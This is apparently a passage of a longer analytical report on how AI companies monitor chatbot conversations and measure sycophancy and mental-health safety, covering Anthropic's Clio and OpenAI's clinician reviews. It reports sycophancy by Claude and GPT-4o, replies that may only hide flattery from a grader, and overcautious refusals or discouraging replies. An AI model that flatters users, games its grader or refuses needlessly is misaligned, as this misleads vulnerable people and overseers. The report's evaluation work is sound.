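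Anthropic calculated these percentages with Clio, a tool in which Claude reads the conversations and employees see only counts and descriptions of whole groups. The accuracy of the percentages therefore depends on the accuracy of the tool.

### From a conversation to a group

Suppose a woman tells Claude that she lent her sister Ruth £2,000 for a car, that Ruth has stopped answering her messages, and that she wants to bring up the loan before their mother's birthday. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes what the tool would do with her conversation.

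First, a small Claude model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation. Each answer is called a "facet". One question is what the user wanted overall, which the model must answer in at most two sentences and without names. For example, it might write that the user asked how to approach a relative about an unpaid loan. An ordinary program fills in simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

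Next, Clio groups conversations with similar answers. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into k groups, where k can be in the thousands. It starts with k trial centres, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Tamkin and colleagues keep the exact values of k secret, because someone running a network of fake accounts could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice.

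A larger Claude model then names each group. It reads 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside, and writes a title and a two-sentence description that fit the first set but not the second. The woman's conversation might end up in "Advise on money disputes between relatives". Claude also proposes broader headings and files each group under the best one, level by level, until the top level has few enough headings for a person to take in. Staff can browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour the groups by another facet, for example to see where Claude most often refuses to help. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

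Clio's groups depend on the question used to sort the conversations. If that question had been how the user felt, the woman would be in a different group, perhaps with people whose landlords had stopped replying to them.

### Privacy at each stage

The instructions for the first step tell the model to leave out private details, so Ruth's name should already be gone. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. The model that names the groups is also told to omit private details. Another model rates every description for privacy from 1 to 5 so that Clio can remove any that might identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues apply this test to small groups as well as individuals, so a description that pointed to a village of 100 people would also fail.

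Anthropic's researchers measured how much private information remained at each stage of Clio in a sample of 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, as did about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. A Claude model made these measurements. It had been right 98% of the time on 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which had invented private details added. Clio offers no mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a result, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

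Privacy specialists at Imperial College London have since tested the protections too, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to identify users from the output of three studies. They could not identify anyone, but they did link one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic planned much higher minimum group sizes for future studies.

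The company also runs a second version of Clio to enforce its rules. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that a small number of authorised staff can trace this version's results back to individual accounts. This version also has no minimum group size. Anthropic has used it to find and ban networks of accounts that were producing spam, and to discover that its safety classifiers were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with a CV. Anthropic is therefore able to find the person behind a pattern, and has decided to do so for misuse but not for research.

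### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about unethical or dangerous subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the test conversations themselves, because Claude was reluctant to write them and wrote them less well.

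They also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in summaries that omitted some topics from long conversations. These summaries usually kept the most harmful request, which suits a search for misuse. But if a man spends an hour on his CV and mentions near the end that he can't see the point of anything, he has not made a harmful request, and Clio could easily group his conversation with those of other job applicants. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered more than one topic, and Clio puts each of these conversations in a single group.

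All of these tests concern what a conversation was about. Judging whether Claude behaved well in it is harder, and Anthropic warns researchers in its 2026 appendix not to cite the published accuracy figures in support of such judgements. The tool also tends to exaggerate. Its instructions favour group names that describe harm clearly, so it may label a group of conversations in which Claude merely agreed with people "uncritical sycophancy". If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will always find something. Anthropic recommends that researchers who want to know how common a behaviour is use a question with fixed answers, and that they include an option for nothing notable having happened if every conversation needs an answer.

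The results also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each use it on about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers first tried their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations. These mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations, whereas a supervisor who doubts a counsellor's summary can ask what the client said.

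An earlier Anthropic study of emotional conversations gives some idea of how well Claude judges behaviour. The *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and that their labels matched Claude's 89.8% of the time on whether Claude had pushed back against the user. This match rate is weak evidence of accuracy if pushback is uncommon. If Claude pushed back in only one conversation in ten, a grader that always answered "no" would match the human labels about 90% of the time.

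### Patterns that are too small to appear

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 follows some dangerous pattern, and Clio discards groups with fewer than 25 conversations. A sample of a million should contain about 10 cases, which Clio would discard even if it grouped them perfectly. The chance that the sample contains 25 or more is about 1 in 20,000. For a 95% chance of at least 25 cases, Anthropic would have to sample about 3.4 million conversations.

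If the minimum is m and the sample has n conversations, a pattern needs a rate of about m/n to have an even chance of appearing. The figure of 25 is invented. Willison writes in *Clio*, a blog post about the launch, that the aim is for no group to represent fewer than 1,000 users. If that means 1,000 users within the sample, far more patterns would fail to appear.

| Conversations in the sample | Rarest visible pattern, minimum of 25 | Rarest visible pattern, minimum of 1,000 |
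|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If Claude's conversations reinforced delusional beliefs at the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4's replies, a million conversations would include 52 cases, which would meet a minimum of 25 but fall far short of 1,000. Clio would also be unlikely to put all 52 together, because it groups conversations by topic. It would put a conversation with someone who believes he has overturned physics among physics questions, and one with someone who believes her neighbours are spying on her among disputes between neighbours.

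Anthropic now combines some groups that are individually too small, but this doesn't solve the problem, because ten dangerous conversations might be kept in a larger group whose label describes something else. For dangers someone has already thought of, a better method is to decide in advance what to look for and have a model check every conversation for it. Anthropic did this before the 2024 American elections, when it picked out conversations about politics and ran Clio on those alone.

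Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even very consequential ones, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. Clio's minimum group size makes it much less sensitive than a clinician reading a random sample, who might recognise a serious failure from one example.

### What Claude told people who asked for guidance

Anthropic randomly sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. A classifier then identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do, with questions such as "Should I…?"

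The definition excludes requests for facts or general opinions. A woman who asks whether she should leave her husband is in the study, but one who asks whether it's normal for husbands to read their wives' messages probably isn't, though she may want the same advice. Keeping one conversation per user stops heavy users from dominating the figures, but it also hides whether someone asked about the same quarrel once or every night.

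Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped people find romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

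Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophantic conversations, at 38%, but Anthropic decided to work on relationships, which had the most in total. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Requests | Share with sycophancy | Conversations with sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | about 4,500 | 25% | about 1,130 |
| All other domains | about 33,100 | about 7% | about 2,260 |
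| Total | 37,657 | 9% | about 3,390 |

Relationship conversations made up an eighth of the requests and a third of the sycophantic cases. Choosing the domain with the most failures makes sense if all the failures are about equally harmful. It would be the wrong choice if, for example, a few people were being encouraged in religious delusions, because a count gives each of them no more weight than someone told that their ex was entirely to blame.

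With 4,500 relationship conversations, chance could shift the 25% by only a point or so. Grader errors could matter much more. Suppose the grader catches 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Then an observed rate of 9% would mean a true rate of only 4.7%, and more than half the flags would be false alarms. The observed 25% for relationships would mean a true rate of 23.5%. If the grader is equally reliable in every domain, the finding that relationships are worse than average holds, but the overall 9% could easily be off by a factor of two.

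The grader may not be equally reliable in every domain. When a widow says she feels her husband's presence in the house, a kind reply that doesn't argue with her could count as tact or as sycophancy. The 38% for spirituality may partly reflect the difficulty of telling the two apart.

### When users push back

Anthropic looked for reasons why Claude was sycophantic so often in relationship conversations, and found that users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic thinks that Claude is less likely to stay neutral under pressure because it was trained to be helpful and empathetic and has only one side of the story.

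The effect of pushback is plausible, but it explains very little of the gap between domains. If Claude gave way at the same rates everywhere, relationship conversations would have a sycophancy rate of

0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% = 10.9%,

and the other domains would have

0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 9% = 10.4%.

The extra arguing accounts for half a percentage point of the actual gap, which is about 18 points. (Both results are above the published average of 9%, so Anthropic probably averaged some of its figures differently.) Most of the gap must have another cause. Either Claude gives in far more easily when the argument is about a partner, or it sides with people before they push back because the partner isn't there to disagree.

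The doubling from 9% to 18% is also partly a result of how the grader measured it. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude held its position when challenged, which Claude could fail only in conversations where someone challenged it.

### Turning the finding into training data

Willison noted that when Clio launched, Anthropic staff described looking for topics on which Claude refused too often, then hiring people and using models to write new training examples on those topics. This let Anthropic avoid training Claude on users' conversations.

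For relationship advice, Anthropic first identified the ways people push back when Claude ends up giving in. Some criticise its first assessment, and others supply a lot of one-sided detail. The company then wrote artificial scenarios with the same features. In an invented example, a man asks whether his girlfriend is selfish, Claude replies that it can't tell from one argument, and he answers with eleven more examples of her selfishness.

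For each scenario, Claude writes two replies. A separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. The reward is therefore based on a written standard, whereas in the GPT-4o update it was based partly on users' approval. The grader can still make mistakes in applying the standard.

Anthropic can't warn the roughly 3,390 people in the sample who got sycophantic replies, because the research version of Clio hides users' identities. Some may have acted on those replies. Anthropic cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to follow guidance from AI, even when the stakes were high.

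### What the halved rate means

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. It measured this with what it calls a stress test. The company selected conversations that users had shared through a feedback button, in which people asked for guidance and earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself, a technique called prefilling, and graded what the model wrote next. Claude tries to stay consistent with what it has already said, so avoiding sycophancy is harder in this test than in a new conversation.

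In one conversation, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy, but that the person had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A good supervisor does something similar, paying attention to the context as well as the question. Mythos Preview, another new model, also improved on the stress test.

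The new models are better at correcting course when a conversation has already gone wrong, at least by Claude's own grading, but this doesn't measure how often their conversations go wrong in the first place. Anthropic made the same distinction in December 2025, when it used prefilling on the previous generation. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of a broad set of older conversations, although it had done very well when another model played the user from the beginning. If the halving carried over to ordinary relationship conversations and nothing else changed, the overall rate of sycophancy would fall from 9% to 7.5%.

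Choosing conversations because a model failed in them can also make the next model look better than it is. Replies vary from one attempt to the next, and models differ in which conversations are difficult for them. Suppose a developer runs an old and a new model on the same 1,000 conversations. For each model, 200 conversations are difficult, and the model is sycophantic in half of those and in 5% of the rest. Only 70 conversations are difficult for both. The developer then picks the 140 in which the old model was sycophantic and runs both models on them again.

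| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic in all 1,000 conversations | 14% | 14% |
| Sycophantic in the 140 where the old model had failed | 37% | 18% |

The new model's rate is half the old one's, although the two are equally sycophantic. The bias is strongest if the failures all came from the older model. In Anthropic's test, the bias is weaker the more of the conversations came from models before Opus 4.6. A fairer test would use conversations chosen without regard to how any model had behaved in them, but most would contain no failure to recover from, so the developer would need many more.

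Other tests of Opus 4.7 showed much less change. Anthropic described the model's overall safety profile at release as similar to that of Opus 4.6. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report on the safety document published with the model (its "system card"), adds that the model's sycophancy scores in an automated audit were very similar to those of earlier models. Anthropic's expert testers also found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the weakness the new training data was meant to correct. The audit covers many situations besides relationships, and earlier models may have scored too well on it to leave much room for improvement. Even so, these results make it hard to believe that Opus 4.7 is half as sycophantic in general.

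The grading raises a further doubt, because Claude graded the replies in both training and the test. Suppose that 40 of every 100 replies are sycophantic, 30 of them openly and 10 too subtly for the grader to detect. Training might make 15 of the open ones honest, which would lower the true number to 25. Or it might only make the flattery in those 15 too subtle to detect, which would leave the true number at 40. Either way, the grader's count would fall from 30 to 15. Anthropic did have people check a small subset of the grades against conversations that users had agreed to share. To tell the two cases apart, it would need people to grade replies from the model before and after training without knowing which version wrote them.

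Even if the improvement is real, the relationship scenarios might not have caused it. Anthropic changes many things between one model and the next, and it says it can't tell how much this training data contributed. Sycophancy also fell in the other kinds of guidance. Anthropic describes this as the lesson generalising, which is possible, since holding a position under pressure takes much the same skill whether the subject is a girlfriend or a business plan. But an unrelated change that made the whole model firmer would have produced the same pattern. Anthropic could test this by training two versions that differ only in whether their training data included the scenarios.

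Making a model firmer can also make it unpleasant. Among the models that Anthropic tested in December 2025, the small Haiku 4.5 was the best at correcting course, at 37%, because its training had emphasised pushback. In testing, users sometimes felt that it pushed back too much. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" (discouraging, dismissive or moralising) responses. A sycophancy score alone would have shown only the improvement. Anthropic counted both faults here, which health researchers would call a balance measure.

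Counting replies can't settle how firm Claude should be, because that depends on what happens to people afterwards. Transcripts rarely show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would otherwise have asked. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional. Others told Claude they had come to it because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Anthropic proposes interviewing people some time after Claude has advised them, which would let it ask how things turned out.

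## OpenAI's revision of ChatGPT with mental health clinicians

Claude did most of the grading in Anthropic's study of personal guidance. Clinicians had a larger part in OpenAI's update to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 3 October 2025, five months after it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. On 27 October, OpenAI announced that the model now fell short of the company's standards 65% to 80% less often in sensitive conversations. These conversations showed signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a period of extreme energy and poor judgement), concerned suicide or self-harm, or suggested emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

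### Defining a good reply

OpenAI describes its method as five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of harm that could occur.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
3. Ask outside mental health and safety experts to review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk by retraining the model and changing the product around it.
5. Measure again, and repeat steps where necessary.

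OpenAI uses the same behaviour taxonomies to teach the model and to measure it. The taxonomy for emotional reliance has to separate people who simply enjoy talking to ChatGPT from people whose attachment to it harms their relationships, well-being or obligations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes these conversations easier.

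A therapist might well ask the same question to help a client get on better with other people, and could find out the following week whether it had worked. In a ChatGPT reply, the question also encourages the user to keep confiding in ChatGPT. A reviewer who sees only this exchange can't tell which effect it had.

OpenAI focused on psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and tend to be severe. It did not make depression a separate priority because its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. Someone who has felt low for months but has no thoughts of suicide therefore seems to fall outside all three areas, although counsellors see many clients like this.

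Besides retraining the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It made several goals more explicit in the Model Spec, including respect for users' real-world relationships and attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models, and OpenAI (2025) confirmed the expansion in the safety document for GPT-5.1, published that November.

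### What the clinicians did

The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them worked on the update, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners. Each did at least one of the following:

- wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health
- analysed the model's replies from a clinical point of view
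- rated the safety of replies from different models
- gave general advice on OpenAI's approach.

OpenAI doesn't say how many clinicians did each kind of work. A clinician who commented once on the general approach counts towards the 170 as much as one who rated hundreds of replies, so the number is a poor guide to how closely clinicians examined the model.

The clinicians' work most resembles the part of supervision that teaches general lessons. When a psychiatrist writes an ideal reply to one prompt, she may influence how the model answers thousands of similar ones. Unlike a clinical supervisor, she can't ask about a patient a week later or insist on a change. OpenAI decides what to do with the clinicians' ratings, as it does with the advice of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

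### Finding rare conversations

OpenAI estimated how many users and messages showed signs of each problem in a given week.

| | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

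OpenAI reported in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If these rates had stayed the same, about 630,000 of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and about 1.35 million would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added to get a total.

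Users with possible psychosis or mania also show signs of it in only a small share of their messages. That share is about one in seven if they write as many messages as everyone else, and lower if they write more.

As in the search for rare failures, most flags here would be false alarms. A hypothetical classifier for finding these users might have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of true cases, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged. Among a million users, 700 of them true cases, it would flag 630 true cases and miss 70. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 9,990 people, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

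A developer can make the classifier stricter. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%, about 30% of the flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss 280 of the 700 true cases. The developer could instead run a second check on everyone the original classifier flagged. If this check had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, it would keep 567 of the true cases and about 100 of the false ones, so 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. The 85% figure is optimistic, because two language models reading the same conversation will often misread it in the same way.

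The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. Moving the conversation to a more cautious model does little harm, but sending the police to someone's home could do a great deal.

Classifier errors also make the prevalence estimates fragile. The invented classifier flags 1.06% of users, 15 times the true share. A developer that knows the error rates can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

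With the right error rates, the formula recovers the true 0.07%. But if the developer believes the specificity is 99% and it is really 98.9%, the formula gives 0.18%. If it is really 99.1%, the formula gives a negative number. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, and that its estimates may "change materially". It gave no margins of error. The estimates are good evidence that such conversations are a small share of ChatGPT's total but still very numerous. They can't show whether one problem is twice as common as another.

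### Three measurements of the improvement

OpenAI measured the improvement using production traffic, clinicians' ratings, and automated tests. The last row of the table converts the automated test scores into a reduction in failures so that the results of all three methods can be compared.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic: estimated fall in replies that did not fully comply, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
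| Clinicians: fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (n = 677) | 52% (n = 630) | 42% (n = 507) |
| Automated tests: share of replies that complied, August's GPT-5 and the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |
| Automated tests: fall in failures, calculated from the scores | 89% | 61% | 94% |

All three methods showed an improvement in every area, so the model probably got better by OpenAI's standards, but their estimates of how much differ. For psychosis and mania, the automated tests suggest that nearly nine in ten failures disappeared, while the clinicians' ratings suggest about four in ten.

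The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model than the August GPT-5 used in the other comparisons. The different baseline alone can't explain why they saw less improvement. Unless August's GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, the update should have shown at least as much improvement over the older model. The rest of the difference must come from the choice of conversations, the graders or chance.

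The choice of conversations probably explains much of it. OpenAI built its tests around cases where existing models did not yet give ideal replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The tests for emotional reliance and for psychosis and mania were new, and OpenAI ran them retrospectively on the August model. A test made from an old model's failures tends to exaggerate its successor's improvement, as in Anthropic's stress test.

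Two self-harm tests already existed when the August model came out. Scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% for conversations about intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions, so failures fell by 47% and 44%, close to what the clinicians found. The older tests may also have left less room for improvement because OpenAI had been working on suicide and self-harm for longer.

The graders differ too. The automated grader applies the same taxonomy that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, whereas a clinician may dislike a reply for a reason the taxonomy doesn't include. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply, or whether any of them had also written the ideal replies.

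The clinicians' samples were fairly small. They total 1,814 replies, which matches the "more than 1,800" that OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed, so each sample probably includes replies from both models. If each model wrote half of the 677 replies and 40% of GPT-4o's were undesired, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% improvement would run from about 23% to 51%. The differences between 39%, 42% and 52% could easily be due to chance.

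Production traffic consists of real conversations, but OpenAI can grade only those its system detects. Suppose the old model replied badly to 30% of the 630 people the hypothetical classifier found and 80% of the 70 it missed. The second rate could be higher because signs too subtle for the classifier are often too subtle for the model. That makes 189 failures among the people the classifier found and 56 among the others. If an update then prevents 65% of the failures the developer can see and none of the rest, it reduces total failures by only about 50%. The production figure for self-harm also covers a period in which OpenAI was adding other safeguards, so the improvement can't all be attributed to retraining.

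None of these measurements is a health outcome. A compliant reply to a suicidal man might be warm, ask about his safety and give him a crisis line number. OpenAI did not report whether people who received such replies called the number, told a friend or were alive a month later.

Medical audits have the same limit, but for some standards it hardly matters. Trials have shown that the stomach-protecting drug in the earlier audit example prevents bleeding, so a doctor who prescribes it more often is very probably helping patients. OpenAI has no comparable evidence that following its taxonomy prevents suicide attempts or gets people with psychosis to a doctor. A plausible standard can also be wrong. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. A developer that counted every refusal as safe could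 therefore improve its compliance score while making things worse for users.

OpenAI could measure outcomes more directly by releasing an update to a randomly chosen half of users first, then asking willing users in both halves how they were a few weeks after a difficult conversation. Many of the people in the most danger would not reply, but OpenAI could still use the replies it received to test whether responses that score well under its taxonomy help users.

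### When clinicians disagree

OpenAI's clinicians did not always agree on whether a reply was desirable. Their inter-rater agreement ranged from 71% to 77%, depending on the subject, which OpenAI calls "fair".

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved 70% of replies at random, they would agree on 58% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the clinicians had each approved 70% of replies and agreed on 74%, their kappa would be (0.74 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38.

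The percentages also don't show how many replies would divide a larger group. Three clinicians who rate the same reply either all agree or split two to one, and in a split only one of the three possible pairs agrees. For pairs to agree 74% of the time, all three must agree on 61% of replies and split on 39%. A developer that decided by majority vote would overrule one of the three clinicians on about two in five replies.

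Experts could reasonably disagree about one of OpenAI's published examples, since the right reply may depend on the patient. In the example, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The reply says plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down, and recommends contacting a professional, a trusted person or a crisis line. One psychiatrist might approve because the reply doesn't feed the delusion. Another might worry that a flat contradiction will make the user stop talking, and prefer to ask about sleep and safety before discussing what is real.

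In supervision, such a disagreement usually leads to questions about the patient, such as how long he has believed this, whether he lives alone, and whether he has stopped taking medication. The answers may settle the disagreement, and if they don't, the practitioner can try one approach and change it the next week. But the policy OpenAI chose applies to everyone who uses ChatGPT, including those for whom the overruled clinician was right.

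A single policy can produce different replies in different situations. It can have the model ask a question when experts disagree because they lack a fact, or recommend different services in different countries. This works only if the people who write the policy know why the experts disagreed, which a rating of "undesirable" doesn't show.

Even when clinicians agree on a judgement, the reasons behind it are easily lost. In an invented example, a woman tells ChatGPT that it is the only one she talks to now. Clinicians reviewing the conversation agree that isolation is making her worse, so they write a criterion that the reply should encourage her to contact friends or family. One of them adds that this would be bad advice if she were hiding from her family. The others agree, but nothing in the conversation suggests that she is, and they leave the exception out of the criterion. A model trained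 on many such criteria could later urge a woman who has left a violent husband to ring relatives who want her to go back to him. A counsellor who had heard the discussion would be more likely to know when the criterion doesn't apply.

Experts agree more when the criteria are precise. In *DistressBench*, a test from Scale AI, three clinicians judged replies against narrow yes-or-no criteria about suicide and self-harm. Their average kappa was 0.64, well above the rough estimate of 0.38 for OpenAI's clinicians, although the two groups judged different conversations. Agreement was higher partly because the questions were narrower, since clinicians can agree that a reply mentions a crisis line and still disagree about whether the reply was good.

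Agreement among the clinicians in *DistressBench* was lowest, at 75.1%, on whether a reply had recognised the person's distress. Rein and colleagues traced this to an unstated standard. Some clinicians wanted the reply to name the distress, while others accepted a reply that showed understanding without naming it. Writing down either rule would probably have raised agreement, whether or not it was the better rule for the person in distress. The clinicians also did not reliably agree on the safety of individual turns, so the team could not explain why models did worse in longer conversations. A developer trying to find when a conversation started to go wrong faces the same difficulty.

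### Weighted criteria and MentalHealthBench

OpenAI's more recent tests use criteria of this kind. HealthBench, which it released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. DHInsights reported that physicians assigned each criterion points based on its importance, and that a language model, GPT-4.1, checked whether a reply met it.

Several AI companies now publish HealthBench scores with their new models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) found, after two rounds of clinician review, that only 610 of HealthBench's conversations, or 12.2%, concerned mental health. A model that scored 40% on those 610 and 70% on the rest would still get about 66% overall, so the overall score could hide a serious weakness in mental health.

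On 23 September 2026, OpenAI launched a separate test for mental health. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that most existing tests concentrate on emergencies and judge replies by broad criteria fixed in advance. The new test is meant to include everyday stress, difficult relationships and helping someone else through a hard time. This partly fills a gap in the 2025 taxonomies, which covered psychosis better than low mood lasting months.

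More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for mental health conversations. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief from China, reports that the experts came from 22 countries and that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, with 5,262 weighted criteria. The imagined users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. Because the conversations are synthetic, OpenAI could publish the benchmark without exposing anyone's private messages.

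*DistressBench* scores each reply against a list of criteria specific to that conversation. Clinicians give each criterion a weight from 1 to 20, and the score is the total weight of the criteria the reply meets divided by the total weight on the list. This invented list, for a conversation with a suicidal user, shows what the score can hide.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
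| Asks directly about suicide | 10 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a local crisis line | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Encourages the user to contact someone tonight | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Responds warmly | 6 | Yes | No |
| Gives no information about methods | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids lecturing | 4 | Yes | No |
| **Score** | 40 | **75%** | **75%** |

Reply A is kind but omits the most important question, while Reply B includes it but words it so coldly that the user may not answer. A supervisor would give the two writers very different advice, and she might consider A's omission serious enough to phone the client that day. The list still records which criteria each reply missed, so a developer who looks beyond the total can see the difference.

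Longer replies can satisfy more criteria by including more, and Rein and colleagues found that their ranking of models was sensitive to reply length. They also found only weak evidence that the scores matched clinicians' overall judgement of whether a reply was adequate. Their panel of three AI judges agreed with individual clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.73 against 0.64), though taking a majority of three judges evens out some of the errors a single clinician would make. For these tests, the choice of criteria and weights may therefore matter more than who applies them.

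MentalHealthBench averages about 4.3 criteria per conversation, compared with 9.6 in *DistressBench*. A shorter list may focus on what matters most, but it leaves more of the reply unexamined. The test also has few conversations in each language, about 64 if OpenAI divided them evenly. With that many, a finding that 10% of a model's replies in one language were poor would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

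Publishing the test lets outsiders run it and dispute its criteria, which they can't do with a company's internal tests. But it also lets developers train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make a high score much less meaningful. Rein and colleagues keep half of *DistressBench* private for this reason.

OpenAI has also been moving beyond tests with fixed conversations, in which the user's messages stay the same whatever the model writes. In February 2026 it said it was simulating extended conversations about mental health, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists tests with "adversarial user simulations". In such a test, another model can play a user who objects, changes the subject or returns to a dangerous request, which can reveal a model that responds well at first but gives in after twenty messages. The outside research group Transluce used simulated users on a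 large scale in 2026 and found that newer models handled obvious crises much better but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide.

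## What conversation records show about the people in them

Tests with simulated users can't show how conversations affect real people. A supervisor can ask about a client again the following week, but an AI developer has only what people type, and few users come back to say how things turned out. Researchers have tried to learn more by asking users how they are and by reading everything one person has written to a chatbot, sometimes over years.

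### Usage data and a four-week trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT through usage data and an experiment. For the usage data, software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence or pet names, and nobody read the conversations. The team concentrated on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, comparing a random group of them with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on at least one day.

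Even among about 6,000 power users, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The team also followed power users for up to three months. Most changed little or showed fewer signs, but a minority showed more, and the team couldn't tell why from the records. If a woman sounds lonelier in November than in September, a supervisor would ask whether ChatGPT is drawing her away from her friends or her partner has moved out.

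OpenAI surveyed some users with 11 questions and received 4,076 replies. People who said they considered ChatGPT a friend also showed more affection and sought more support in their conversations, which suggests the classifiers measure something real. But this comparison covered only about 400 people, all of whom had chosen to answer.

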